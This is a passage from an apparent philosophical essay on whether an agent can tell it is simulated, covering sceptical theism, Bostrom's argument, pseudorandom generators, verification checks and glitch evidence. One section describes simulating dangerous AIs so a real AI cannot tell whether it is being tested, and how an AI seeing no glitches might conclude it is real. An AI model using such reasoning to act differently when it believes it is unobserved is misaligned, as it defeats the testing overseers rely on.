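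The condition applies to arguments about builders. Someone who can see no reason to simulate a world with hundreds of thousands of species of beetle, and concludes that nobody did, needs grounds for thinking that she would probably recognise the reason if there was one. Similarly, someone who can see no way to fake a neutrino detector, and concludes that there is no way, needs grounds for thinking that he would have found it.

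Perrine and Wykstra explain that this modesty is conditional, so an atheist can accept it too. Likewise, a person who doesn't believe there is a far more intelligent builder can accept that we would probably not understand one.

Wykstra's original wording rules out too much. Perrine describes a parent who infers that their child is asleep at nap time today because the child has slept at that time every day for three months. The parent's evidence would be the same even if the child were awake today, so Wykstra's condition would make this ordinary inference unreasonable. Wykstra and Perrine have since restated the condition to require that the evidence have a probability below one half if the conclusion is false.

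This threshold is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Suppose 40% of contaminated needles have visible dirt on them and clean ones never do. A contaminated needle will then look clean 60% of the time, so the doctor fails Wykstra's condition. But seeing no dirt still has a likelihood ratio of 100/60 in favour of a clean needle. If she started at 50%, she should now be 62.5% confident that it is clean. Likewise, an agent that fails the condition may still have weak evidence about its builder, though not enough for a firm conclusion.

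The comparison with parents is disputed. *Reconsidering the parent analogy* (2012) finds serious flaws in the only defence of it then in print, and *The parent analogy* (2017) argues that the amount of inexplicable evil we meet is not what the analogy would lead us to expect. Rowe answered that a God who couldn't explain the suffering would at least comfort those who suffer. These philosophers can all assume that God is good. An agent wondering about its builder can't assume even that, so it is like a novice watching a grandmaster without knowing whether the grandmaster is trying to win.

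### Can the agent trust anything the builder tells it?

Critics object that sceptical theists cannot confine this modesty to the purpose of suffering. Suppose someone suggests that God is deceiving us about the age of the Earth. A theist would naturally reply that God has no reason to do so, but a sceptical theist can't conclude this merely from seeing no reason herself. Jonback cites Ian Wilks's example in which the Sun orbits the Earth and all the astronomical evidence against this is part of a divine strategy we don't understand.

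Sceptical theists answer that we can know things without first ruling out deception. On some theories of knowledge, a person whose eyes work reliably can know there is a table in front of her without proving that nobody is deceiving her. On others, she may trust her senses until she has a reason not to.

An agent with no particular reason to suspect a builder can trust its senses, but that trust is harder to justify once it has such a reason. Chalmers (2022), in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, asks us to suppose that nine in ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms that look exactly like real ones. Suppose you see a real zebra and your eyes are working perfectly. If you know about the holograms, you should still be 90% confident that you are looking at a hologram. Similarly, an agent that learns that most agents with experiences like its own are simulated can't use its view of a table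 to show that it is an exception.

The objection weakens beliefs more when they have only one source. Perrine's example is an eternal afterlife. Many religions hold that we know about it only because God has told us. If we can't judge whether God might have a good reason to deceive us, it is hard to see why we should believe in it.

The same may be true of an agent's beliefs about its builder. Suppose the pop-up window in Bostrom's example added that the builders were the agent's descendants and wished it well. Those claims would be only as reliable as whoever wrote them. The agent could ask the builder to demonstrate its power, but this would not show that the builder was honest.

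### If we are simulated, what do we know about computers?

The simulation argument relies on physics and computer science to show that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations. But if we are simulated, our physics describes the simulation, and the machine running it may obey different laws. Besnard objects in *Refutations of the Simulation Argument* that the conclusion therefore undermines the premises.

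Bostrom replies with two conditional statements:

- If we are in a simulation, the outside world permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third possibility in his trilemma is true.
- If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is sound, and the original argument goes through.

We either are or are not in a simulation, so he concludes that the trilemma holds in both cases.

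The first statement claims too much if the third possibility means that nearly everybody with experiences like ours is simulated. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, points out that a builder might need a galaxy-sized computer to simulate just one person, in which case most people might not be simulated. The reply therefore supports only a weaker claim with four possibilities: I am simulated, or civilisations like ours nearly always die out, or they hardly ever run such simulations, or nearly everyone like me is simulated.

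Birch also accuses Bostrom of selective scepticism. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computers to show that the simulations are possible. But he also needs us to have no evidence about whether we are simulated, not even the evidence that we have real human hands, to show that we should treat ourselves as random members of a mixed population. Birch finds it odd that somebody could know the ultimate limits of computation without knowing whether she has hands.

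Bostrom supports the second step with a comparison. If 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects, and you know nothing else, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Birch changes the example so that only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. For example, suppose there are 60 carriers and 40 non-carriers, and all 40 non-carriers but only 6 carriers are told "60%". Of the 46 people who hear "60%", 6 are carriers, so if you hear it, you should be about 13% confident that you are a carrier.

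Our evidence about computers may be reliable if we are not simulated, but it could be meaningless if we are. How this evidence should affect our confidence depends on how many simulated people see computers like ours, which in turn depends on what builders choose to show them.

An agent might try to work out the minimum computing power of the machine simulating it. Chalmers argues that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can too, which is correct if our world really has that capacity. Birch replies that a builder could create the appearance of powerful computers by simulating one observer's experiences, without computing what those computers would compute. An agent can partly get around this by factoring very large numbers, as long as the builder doesn't tamper with the checking. But that sets a minimum only for calculations somebody has actually done. Nobody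 has simulated a population of conscious people, and the claim that we could is an extrapolation from our physics.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues from the same point that advanced civilisations will probably decide against running simulations. A civilisation that discovers how to run them with few resources has learned only about resources inside its own world, and these may not match what the outside machine can spare. If the civilisation might itself be simulated, it risks overloading that machine and ending its own existence.

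Birch accepts that selective scepticism is reasonable in one situation. Suppose you know that two people in the world have exactly the same experiences, but one has a body and the other is a brain in a vat. You can't tell which you are, but everything the embodied person has learned about the world is true, so the brain's matching beliefs are true as well. If you knew that the brain in the vat saw bananas in a different colour, you would have to give up your beliefs about the colour of bananas but could keep the rest.

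To apply this to simulations, we would need reason to think that simulated people usually see the true limits of computation, and Birch says we have none. Bostrom could answer that his argument concerns builders who recreate their own history, and that they would naturally include their own physics and computers. Whether enough builders want to do that is then part of his second possibility, which he leaves open. On this reading, his reply succeeds as a claim about which beliefs are consistent with each other, but an agent cannot use it to find out which possibility is true, because that again requires knowing what builders want.

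Chalmers replies more boldly that we are probably simulated whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is not, the original argument suggests that we are probably simulated, and if it is, he argues, a simulation is the most likely explanation. The second claim is weak because physicists and engineers could be badly wrong about the future of computing in an unsimulated world, as forecasters of technology often have been. Chalmers himself says that we should keep open the possibility that simulations take too much computing power, and he concedes that the simulation argument easily becomes an argument for doubting some of our scientific knowledge.

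### Arguments that undermine or support themselves

Schwarz uses elementary probability to show why such arguments are unstable. Suppose that if our physics correctly describes the outermost world, we are 90% likely to be simulated. Suppose also that if we are simulated, there is only a 1% chance that our physics is correct about that world. Then the probability that we are simulated and our physics is correct is at most 1%. It must also equal 90% of the probability that our physics is correct. So the probability that our physics is correct is at most about 1.1%, and we should not have relied on it.

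We therefore have to give up either our trust in physics or the rule that we are equally likely to be any of the people with experiences like ours. Schwarz gives up the rule. He thinks we should start by giving a negligible probability to scenarios in which our usual methods of finding things out fail. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, and says we should not try to answer a sceptic using only premises the sceptic accepts.

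He does recognise an exception. On Chalmers's view, the trees and tables in a simulation are real and made of bits, so many of our ordinary beliefs would survive. But we could no longer conclude that nothing exists beyond the world we see. An argument that used only the surviving beliefs would not undermine itself.

*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) uses an argument of the same form to conclude instead that I am a "freak observer", produced by a random fluctuation rather than by evolution and growth. The two conclusions conflict, so at least one of the arguments must fail.

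An argument that undermines its own premises can still teach us something. If an agent uses its physics to conclude that its physics is unreliable, it has learned that something in its picture of the world is wrong, though not what. Physicists would be in this position if they found a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays, because they would have used a theory developed inside the world to find a reason to doubt that the theory describes reality at its most fundamental level.

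Arguments against simulation, by contrast, are consistent with their own premises. Vazza concludes from our physics that a builder in a universe like ours could not simulate the Earth in detail. If we are not simulated, our physics is sound, so his conclusion supports the premises he started from. But that is no reason to believe it, just as a witness's claim that he always tells the truth is no reason to believe him. A simulated agent with the same physics textbooks would find the argument just as consistent.

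### If the builder corrupts the reasoning itself

All of this assumes that the agent can follow an argument correctly. Descartes asked in the *Meditations* whether God might make him go wrong every time he added two and three or counted the sides of a square. A builder who can remove a memory from a brain might also be able to change how that brain draws conclusions from premises. The agent would then find every line of a faulty proof convincing and feel as certain as someone checking a sound one.

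People usually catch mistakes by checking again or asking somebody else, which works because errors are largely independent. If three people each have a 10% chance of adding up a column wrongly, and they work independently, the chance that all three get it wrong is one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that a builder has altered all three minds in the same way, asking two more people does not reduce that risk.

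Descartes tried to rule out deception by proving that a perfect God exists and would not deceive him. His contemporary Antoine Arnauld objected that the proof depended on the reasoning that was in doubt. Sceptical theism adds another problem, since even someone who accepted the proof would have to explain how she knew that a perfect being could have no good reason to deceive her.

The agent can neither refute nor justify the suggestion that its reasoning is thoroughly corrupt. If it found an argument that its reasoning was worthless, it would have no grounds for trusting that argument, the mathematics of identical inputs, Vinge's principle or the rule for updating odds. This doubt therefore does not support the claim that the agent is simulated, or the claim that a builder can always hide.

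A more definite worry is that the builder has corrupted a few of the agent's beliefs, because the agent can describe this using the reasoning that is still intact. This is the mind control that Chalmers sets aside, and the agent can reasonably ask how likely a builder is to have the access and foresight to do it.

### Doubt in both directions

An agent weaker than its builder has good reason to distrust any claim to have detected a simulation beyond doubt, or to have shown that there isn't one. It has the same reasons to distrust the claim that detection is certainly impossible. Whether a builder could easily hide depends on what its machine can do, how much it can foresee and what it wants, and if we know too little about these things to rule out concealment, we can't guarantee it either.

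Wykstra's condition applies here too. Someone who can't think of a test that would expose a capable builder may conclude that none exists only if he would probably have thought of one had it existed. The 11th-century householder could not have thought of a particle detector. Bostrom writes that the simulators could fake the results of experiments in ways we could not detect "at our current levels of capability", which leaves open whether more capable inhabitants might detect them. This doesn't weaken the argument from identical inputs, which doesn't depend on predicting the builder, but we don't know whether any builder can supply identical inputs.

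The agent may still learn something without settling the question. When it builds its large computers and nobody interferes, it doesn't know whether *q*, the probability that a builder would have interfered, is 0.1 or 0.9, but any value above zero makes the lack of interference evidence against being simulated. If it considers those two values equally likely, it should use their average, 0.5, and lower its probability of being simulated from 50% to about 33%.

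## How much more capable a deceiver must be than the deceived

An agent can ask what a builder would need in order to fool it, even if it knows nothing about the builder's aims. Bostrom expects a capable builder to hide easily, and Beane and colleagues expect one with finite resources to be discoverable in principle, but neither says how much more capable than the agent the builder must be.

Computer scientists have exact answers for a simpler deception, in which a program produces output meant to pass as random. They also know ways for a weak computer to check the work of a strong one. These theorems are about strings of bits and calculations, so any conclusion drawn from them about the builders of simulated worlds is an inference.

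### Differences that take too long to find

No test can distinguish a simulated world from an unsimulated one if both give the agent identical inputs. A builder could also avoid detection when the inputs differ a great deal, as long as finding the difference takes more computation than the agent can do.

*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) uses a coin toss to show that whether an event is random for an observer depends on how much the observer can compute. Alice tosses a coin, and while it is in the air, Bob guesses how it will land. He is right half the time. If he has instruments that record the coin's motion exactly but can't work through the readings before it lands, he is still right only half the time. If he connects the instruments to a powerful enough computer, he may do much better.

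Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test gives noticeably different results on them. To make this exact, Goldreich considers two families of distributions, *X*ₙ and *Y*ₙ, whose strings get longer as *n* grows. A test *D* is feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. It may toss coins, and it outputs 1 or 0. The two families are computationally indistinguishable if, for every feasible *D* and every positive polynomial *p*,

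|Pr[*D*(*X*ₙ) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*Y*ₙ) = 1]| < 1/*p*(*n*)

for all sufficiently large *n*. If an output of 1 means "simulated", the left-hand side is the difference between the test's hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

The total variation distance allows for every possible test, however long it takes, so it can be large even when this difference is tiny. Suppose a program turns each string of 100 bits into a string of 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, so the distance between its output and truly random bits is almost exactly 1. A nearly perfect test is to run the program on all 2¹⁰⁰ starting strings and check whether the given string comes out. At a trillion runs a second, this would take about 40 billion years. If no test is much faster, the output is as good as random for anybody with much less time than that.

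The agent with the radiation counter could turn a 5-point difference into near certainty by listening for 1,000 minutes. Repetition wouldn't help if the real and simulated data were computationally indistinguishable. Goldreich states that if feasible programs can produce both kinds of data, and no feasible test can distinguish them from one sample, then none can do so from any polynomial number of samples.

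The reason is that a test for many samples would also provide a test for one. Suppose an observer could distinguish 1,000 fake samples from 1,000 genuine ones, with a hit rate 10 percentage points above her false-alarm rate. If she replaced the genuine samples with fakes one at a time, the result would change by 10 points in total, so at least one replacement would change it by 0.01 points or more. She could then test a single unknown sample by making the other 999 herself and running the test on all 1,000. Even a gap this small matters because the definition requires the gap for a single sample to shrink faster than 1/*p*(*n*) for every polynomial *p*, and dividing by the number of samples doesn't shrink it that fast.

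*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes human minds in a similar way. A person's state of mind may in principle contain enough information to classify it as real or simulated, even though the person lacks the computing power to do so.

### Fooling an observer who has more time

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer string that looks random to some class of observers. The generators used in cryptography run in a fixed polynomial time but have to fool every polynomial-time observer, including those with far more time than the generator. Umans's *Pseudo-Random Generators (PRGs) for BPP* describes such a generator as taking *m*ᶜ steps to produce *m* bits, where *c* is fixed, and fooling observers who use *m*ᵉ operations, for every value of *e*. If *c* were 2, for example, an observer could perform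 *m*¹⁰ operations on the bits and still learn nothing useful, once *m* was large enough.

A fast generator can fool a slow, thorough observer because some calculations are much easier to do than to undo. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. Computer scientists call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Hardness vs. Randomness*, by Nisan and Wigderson, describes how earlier generators used such a function, *f*. They applied *f* repeatedly to a random seed *X*₀ to get *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, and took their output bits from this sequence. Anyone who could tell these bits from random ones could use the same method to reverse *f*.

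The observer can know the generator's entire program, as long as she doesn't know the seed. If she knew the seed, she could expose the generator by running the program herself. The generator's advantage is therefore its access to the seed, and it doesn't need more computing power or intelligence than she has.

Goldreich states that generators of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science by showing that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The observer's equipment matters too. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so a generator that relied on factoring would not fool an observer who had one.

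Nisan and Wigderson designed a generator to remove the coin tosses from programs that use them. Their method runs such a program once for every possible seed, with the generator's output in place of the coin tosses, and takes a majority vote. Trying every seed already takes time that grows exponentially with the seed's length, so an equally slow generator does little harm. The generator can therefore use more time than the observers it has to fool.

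Their generator computes each output bit by applying a hard function to a different selection of the seed's bits. In a toy version, 25 seed bits are arranged in a five-by-five grid. There are 125 selections, so the generator turns 25 bits into 125. Each selection takes one bit from each column, and any two selections share at most two bits. Because the selections overlap so little, the output bits an observer has already seen barely help her predict the next one. A real version would need a much longer seed and a function that is actually hard to compute.

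This generator can rely on a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions. There only has to be a function, computable in exponential time, that small circuits cannot approximate. But the generator fails against an observer who has somewhat more time than the generator takes, because she could run it on every seed and check whether any of them gave the string she was looking at.

Goldreich adds that a generator with unlimited or extremely generous running time can fool a very large class of observers without any unproven assumption. This suggests that a builder could deceive an agent by using a vastly bigger machine, but that may not be the only way. If one-way functions exist, a builder could deceive even an agent that had more computing power than the builder, at least about things that are supposed to look random. For example, the builder could compute every click of the agent's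 radiation counter from a secret seed, and the agent could analyse the clicks for years without finding a pattern.

An agent could have more computing power than the builder only if its brain or computers were outside the builder's machine, as with a brain in a vat. An agent that the machine computes cannot calculate more than the machine does. For such an agent, the result means that the builder doesn't need much more computing power than it uses to run the agent's world.

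The comparison with generators has limits. Most of a world isn't random, and a secret seed doesn't help a builder keep planets in their orbits or give the right answer to a calculation the agent can check. The definition also guarantees only that tests fail when *n* is large enough, and doesn't specify how large. And a builder might use a poor generator. Goldreich warns that the generators in common use have at best passed a list of statistical tests, which doesn't mean they will pass the next one. An agent that invented a new test might catch a builder who relied on such a list.

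### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the result of multiplying two matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another. Each row gives one number in the new list, found by multiplying each entry in the row by the matching entry in the old list and adding the results. The product *AB* of two matrices is the matrix that has the same effect as applying *B* and then *A*.

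Suppose an agent asks a supercomputer it doesn't trust to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and gets back a matrix *C*. Checking *C* by redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way would take about *n*³ steps. Instead, the agent makes a vector *r* by tossing a coin to set each entry to 0 or 1. It computes *Br*, applies *A* to the result, and compares the answer with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two always agree. One round takes about 3*n*² steps. When *n* is 10,000, that is 300 million steps, compared with a trillion for the whole product.

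Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The supercomputer returns (19, 22) and (43, 51), with the last entry wrong. The agent's coin flips can produce four different vectors.

| Vector *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
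| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

One round misses this error half the time, and no error is missed more often than that, whatever the size of the matrix. For any wrong entry of *C*, the possible vectors can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position that multiplies that entry. Changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both vectors, and at least one of them reveals the error. After twenty rounds with separate coin tosses, the agent's chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. This holds however intelligent or powerful the supplier of *C* is, as long as the supplier doesn't know the vectors beforehand.

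A builder who knows that the agent will choose (1, 1) can return the rows (19, 22) and (42, 51). Two entries are now wrong, but 42 and 51 still add up to 93, so the test misses both errors. With matrices this small, the agent could prevent this by also using (1, 0) and (0, 1), which together check every entry. When *n* is 10,000, a builder who foresaw all twenty vectors could still cheat by adding errors to a row that cancel out for every vector. Finding those errors means solving 20 equations with 10,000 unknowns, and such a system always has solutions in which the errors are not all zero.

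A builder whose machine computes the agent and its surroundings determines the agent's coin tosses, even though the agent can't predict them. The builder therefore has several ways to know the vector. It could work out how the coins will fall before it supplies *C*, let the agent toss them and then rewind the simulation to supply a different *C*, or make the coins fall as it likes. If the builder uses this access, passing the test doesn't show that anyone multiplied the matrices.

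Tests that need no coins have a similar weakness. An agent can confirm that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. But a builder who controlled which number the agent thought of could have picked the two primes first and never factored anything. So an agent that tries to measure the computing power available in its world, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever AI to do, has to assume that the builder isn't choosing its questions.

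Interactive proofs extend this kind of checking to much harder problems. A weak verifier questions a prover, who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, not just in how their dots are labelled. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it was. If the structures differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and the prover has to guess. A liar has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty rounds. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who would win many board games of limited length if both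 sides played perfectly. In Shamir's method, the prover may see the verifier's random choices only after giving the answers they test. A builder who foresaw or set those choices could cheat here too.

### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose the builder has no such access or doesn't use it, and every check the agent makes comes out right. The agent can then infer that whatever runs its world has at least the computing power needed to produce those answers, which a capable builder would have.

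These checks test only whether an answer is correct. A real supercomputer that works properly will pass, and so will a simulated one if the builder's machine correctly computes what it does. A pass is therefore equally likely with a capable builder or no builder, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. It is evidence only against builders too weak to have found the answers. If the supercomputer kept failing, the agent should consider a faulty machine much more likely than a builder trying to save computation on matrix multiplication.

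Even a cleverer interactive proof could not show an agent that nobody is running its world. The method works for claims about calculations, such as whether two networks differ, and this is a different kind of claim. An unsimulated world also has no outside prover to make the claim and answer questions about it.

In *Because you asked*, Aaronson describes the simulation hypothesis as unfalsifiable. That description fits the general claim that some builder is running the world, but not claims about a particular kind of builder.

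### A world that simulates itself

Chalmers and Aaronson both doubt that a universe could simulate itself in full. Neukart and colleagues go further and claim that no computer, however powerful, can simulate a universe from within it. Intelligent life would probably arise in an accurate simulation and run simulations of its own, so the computer at the top would have to supply the resources for an endless series of worlds.

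In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) argues that a world could contain a computer that simulates that entire world, including the computer itself. He assumes that the world is computable, meaning that a program with a full description of its starting state can work out its state at any later time. He also assumes that the world contains a computer that can run any program and whose memory its users can always extend. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets either condition.

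A world that contains such a computer can simulate any computable world. It seems harder for the world to simulate itself, because the program has to compute what the computer will do while running that same program. The program would apparently have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever.

The logician Stephen Kleene showed how to avoid this with his recursion theorem, which says roughly that a program can get hold of its own text and use it in a calculation. An instruction in English can do something similar:

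Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction reproduces the whole line. The words in quotation marks copy only the part needed to rebuild the line, so there is no endless series of copies. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's technique to design sets of coloured tiles that simulate themselves. The tiles form large square blocks, which fit together by the same rules as the single tiles.

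To apply the theorem to a world, let *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of the whole world at time *t* if the computer's surroundings start in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n*. For any chosen *t*, Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program *n*\* such that, for every *w*,

output of *n*\* on input *w* = *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*).

Wolpert's example is a laptop whose owner can always add memory. She loads *n*\*, enters a description of everything outside the laptop, including herself, and starts it. The laptop eventually stops and outputs a description of the whole world at time *t*, including what the laptop was doing then.

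The laptop always finishes later than the moment it describes. If it finished at time *t*, its memory would have to describe both itself and its surroundings at *t*. A 1,000-bit memory would have to hold its own 1,000 bits and at least one more for the surroundings, which is impossible. The delay also prevents the endless series of simulations. At time *t*, the simulated laptop has not finished its own simulation either, so the program only has to reproduce an unfinished calculation.

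*The Slowdown Theorem* also argues that computers can shortcut the laws of physics only to a limited extent, and that the hypothesis of a simulated universe can therefore account for the past but not predict the future. This limit would not protect a simulated agent that tossed coins to check its builder, because the builder could pause the agent's world for as long as the calculation took.

Wolpert gives an example that makes self-simulation look less mysterious, and calls it a mild form of cheating. A computer stores a description of how its surroundings started, and then only counts steps. When it stops counting, say at step 100, it uses the description to work out what its surroundings were like at that step, and writes the result next to a record of its own state at the same step. Its memory now describes the whole world as it was at step 100. Wolpert also describes a computer that repeats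 this process without stopping, recording a series of moments, each after it has passed.

Wolpert concludes that we might be living in a simulation on a computer that we ourselves run. The people in the simulation would be running the same program on the same computer and would see exactly what we see, so no experiment could tell us whether we were the simulated people or the ones simulating them. However, Wolpert's definition of simulation only requires the computer to produce a correct description of the world at a chosen moment, or at a finite series of moments. Kleene's theorem doesn't establish whether producing that description would create people who lived through the time in between.

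If the simulation would create such people, its builder is no more intelligent than they are and lives under the same laws of physics, with the same kind of computer. The builder just takes longer to compute a period of time than that period lasted. The ability to simulate also doesn't rank worlds from weaker to stronger, because two worlds that both meet Wolpert's conditions can simulate each other. Wolpert considers the possibility that we are simulating the beings who are simulating us. Such worlds could still differ in how quickly they run their simulations.

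A builder might be unable to read the world it runs. Wolpert imagines one that uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the builder lost the key, the simulation would look like noise from outside and take a huge amount of computation to read, but life inside would go on as normal. Such a builder could not look up the vector an agent had chosen for Freivalds's test, though it could have written a program beforehand that used the vector to cheat.

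Wolpert also shows that no general procedure can decide which possible worlds are able to simulate themselves. Some might do so correctly only up to a certain date, after which the simulation would diverge from the world, and he infers that we can never be sure this won't happen to us. The proof doesn't establish that, because a question no procedure can answer for every world may still be answerable for a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether any given pattern in the Game of Life will settle down, but many patterns obviously do.

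Wolpert's proof refutes the idea that a builder's world must logically be more powerful than the world it simulates. But the proof requires a computer whose memory can grow without limit. A computer with a fixed memory could never write out the full state of a world that contained that memory, so Chalmers's doubt about whether a finite universe could simulate itself remains. Wolpert accepts that cosmology might prevent our universe from containing the computer he needs. In a universe like ours, Vazza's energy figures would still apply to anyone who tried to compute the whole universe in full detail.

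## What an agent learns from seeing no glitches

A builder powerful enough to hide a simulation may do it badly, or may not try. Some simulated worlds would then contain glitches. What an agent learns from never having seen one depends on how many builders are careless, and therefore on what builders want.

Yudkowsky explains the relevant rule of probability in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before an agent looks, its probability for a hypothesis *H* must equal the average of the probabilities it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

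*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) × *P*(not *E*).

Here *E* is the observation of a glitch, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability of simulation, *H*, once the agent has seen one. If seeing a glitch would raise this probability, seeing none must lower it, because the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability the agent started with. When glitches are unlikely, seeing none lowers the probability much less than seeing one would raise it.

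Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. A person makes the same mistake if she counts glitches as evidence of a simulation and also counts their absence, on the grounds that a very good builder would leave none.

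### A register of strange events

Suppose an agent is 20% confident that it is simulated. It is about to check whether its world's register of events that seem to break the laws of nature has any entries for this year. In an unsimulated world, mistakes and fraud lead to at least one entry in 1% of years. The figure is also 1% in a simulation whose builder hides perfectly, but it is 50% if the builder is careless. Of all simulated agents, 30% have careless builders. The table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 agents.

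| The agent's world | Agents | Report this year | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 |
| Simulated by a hiding builder | 1,400 | 14 | 1,386 |
| Simulated by a careless builder | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 394 | 9,606 |

Of the 394 agents who find a report, 314 are simulated, so finding one should raise an agent's confidence that it is simulated from 20% to about 80%. Finding none should lower that confidence from 20% to about 17.6%, because 1,686 of the 9,606 agents who find none are simulated.

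Recording no glitches raises the probability that a skilled builder is hiding the simulation, from 14% to 14.4%. It raises the probability that the world is unsimulated in the same proportion, from 80% to 82.4%, because an empty record is equally likely in both cases. The probability of a careless builder falls by the sum of these two increases.

An agent learns from more empty registers only up to a point. If the years are independent, fewer than one of the 600 agents with careless builders would still have seen no report after ten years. By then, an agent that has seen no report has practically ruled out a careless builder, and its confidence that it is simulated has fallen to 14.9%. More quiet years won't change that figure, because they can't distinguish a hiding builder from no builder.

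Changing the share of careless builders, and nothing else, gives very different results.

| Simulated agents with careless builders | Confidence after a report | Confidence after no report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 27% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 60% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 17.6% |
| All | 93% | 11.2% |

If every builder hides its glitches, even a report of a glitch is no evidence of a simulation, because all such reports are mistakes or frauds. The agent can't learn from observation how often builders hide glitches, since it has seen the work of at most one builder. Two agents who agree about everything they have observed can therefore disagree about whether it is evidence that they are simulated.

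### Why people report glitches

Some people in our world say they have seen glitches. Bostrom is very sceptical of these reports, because we should expect to hear them occasionally even if nobody is simulating us. Hallucinations, psychiatric problems, visual illusions, faulty memories, self-deception and fraud would all produce them. He adds that these causes are still the most plausible explanation even if we are in a simulation.

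If one person in a million sincerely but mistakenly reports something impossible each year, a world of 8 billion people produces 8,000 such reports. If a careless builder's faults add another 100, almost 99% of the 8,100 reports are still mistaken. The total wouldn't reveal the faults either, because it would typically vary by about 90 from year to year by chance alone, and nobody knows the usual rate of mistaken reports precisely enough to notice an extra 1%.

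So the existence of reports is almost no evidence, and the register in the example would need a strict entry requirement to limit false reports to one year in every hundred. It might accept only events that several independent instruments recorded. This would exclude most hallucinations and faulty memories, but also any real glitch that only one person saw. The register would also leave out a fault that occurred regularly, because physicists would describe it as a law.

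### What builders might want

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons for running a simulated world. A builder might want to replay history from different starting conditions, find out how often civilisations destroy themselves, bring back people who have died, or be entertained. Some of these aims give the builder more reason to hide than others.

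One aim on their list would require the builder to hide even though it wanted the inhabitants to suspect a simulation. Humans might arrange for a future benevolent AI to simulate huge numbers of dangerous AIs. A real dangerous AI would then have to consider that it might be simulated, and might be afraid to harm anyone. This works only if the real AI can't tell that it is real. If the simulated worlds had frequent glitches, an AI that saw none could conclude that it was probably real.

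Turchin and colleagues expect far more glitches in worlds that nobody looks after, such as one left running by a builder who has lost interest. They also argue that simulations that need few resources should outnumber those that need many, and may have weaker control over bugs. This matters because the calculation uses the share of simulated agents who live in carelessly run worlds, which can be very different from the share of builders who are careless. If one careless builder runs a million small worlds and 99 careful builders run a thousand worlds each, 91% of the worlds are run carelessly, although only 1% of the builders are careless.

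Running many worlds could also mean fewer glitches in each. Turchin and colleagues point out that an attentive builder who has run a simulation a very large number of times will have removed most of its bugs early on. They call their conclusions about which simulations are most likely very tentative. It is hard to see how an agent could use arguments like these to decide whether the careless share is 1% or 90%.

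An agent's own life might give it evidence that it is simulated. According to Turchin and colleagues, someone whose life is as adventurous as the Count of Monte Cristo's has more reason than a medieval peasant to think she is in an entertainment simulation. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion about extremely prominent people. If builders simulate only the most interesting people in detail, such people have an extra reason to think they are simulated. But both suggestions apply only to worlds where some people are background figures without minds. If the builder simulates everybody fully, adventurers are as rare inside the simulation as outside it, so an exciting life is not evidence of being simulated.

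### Builders who want the inhabitants to know

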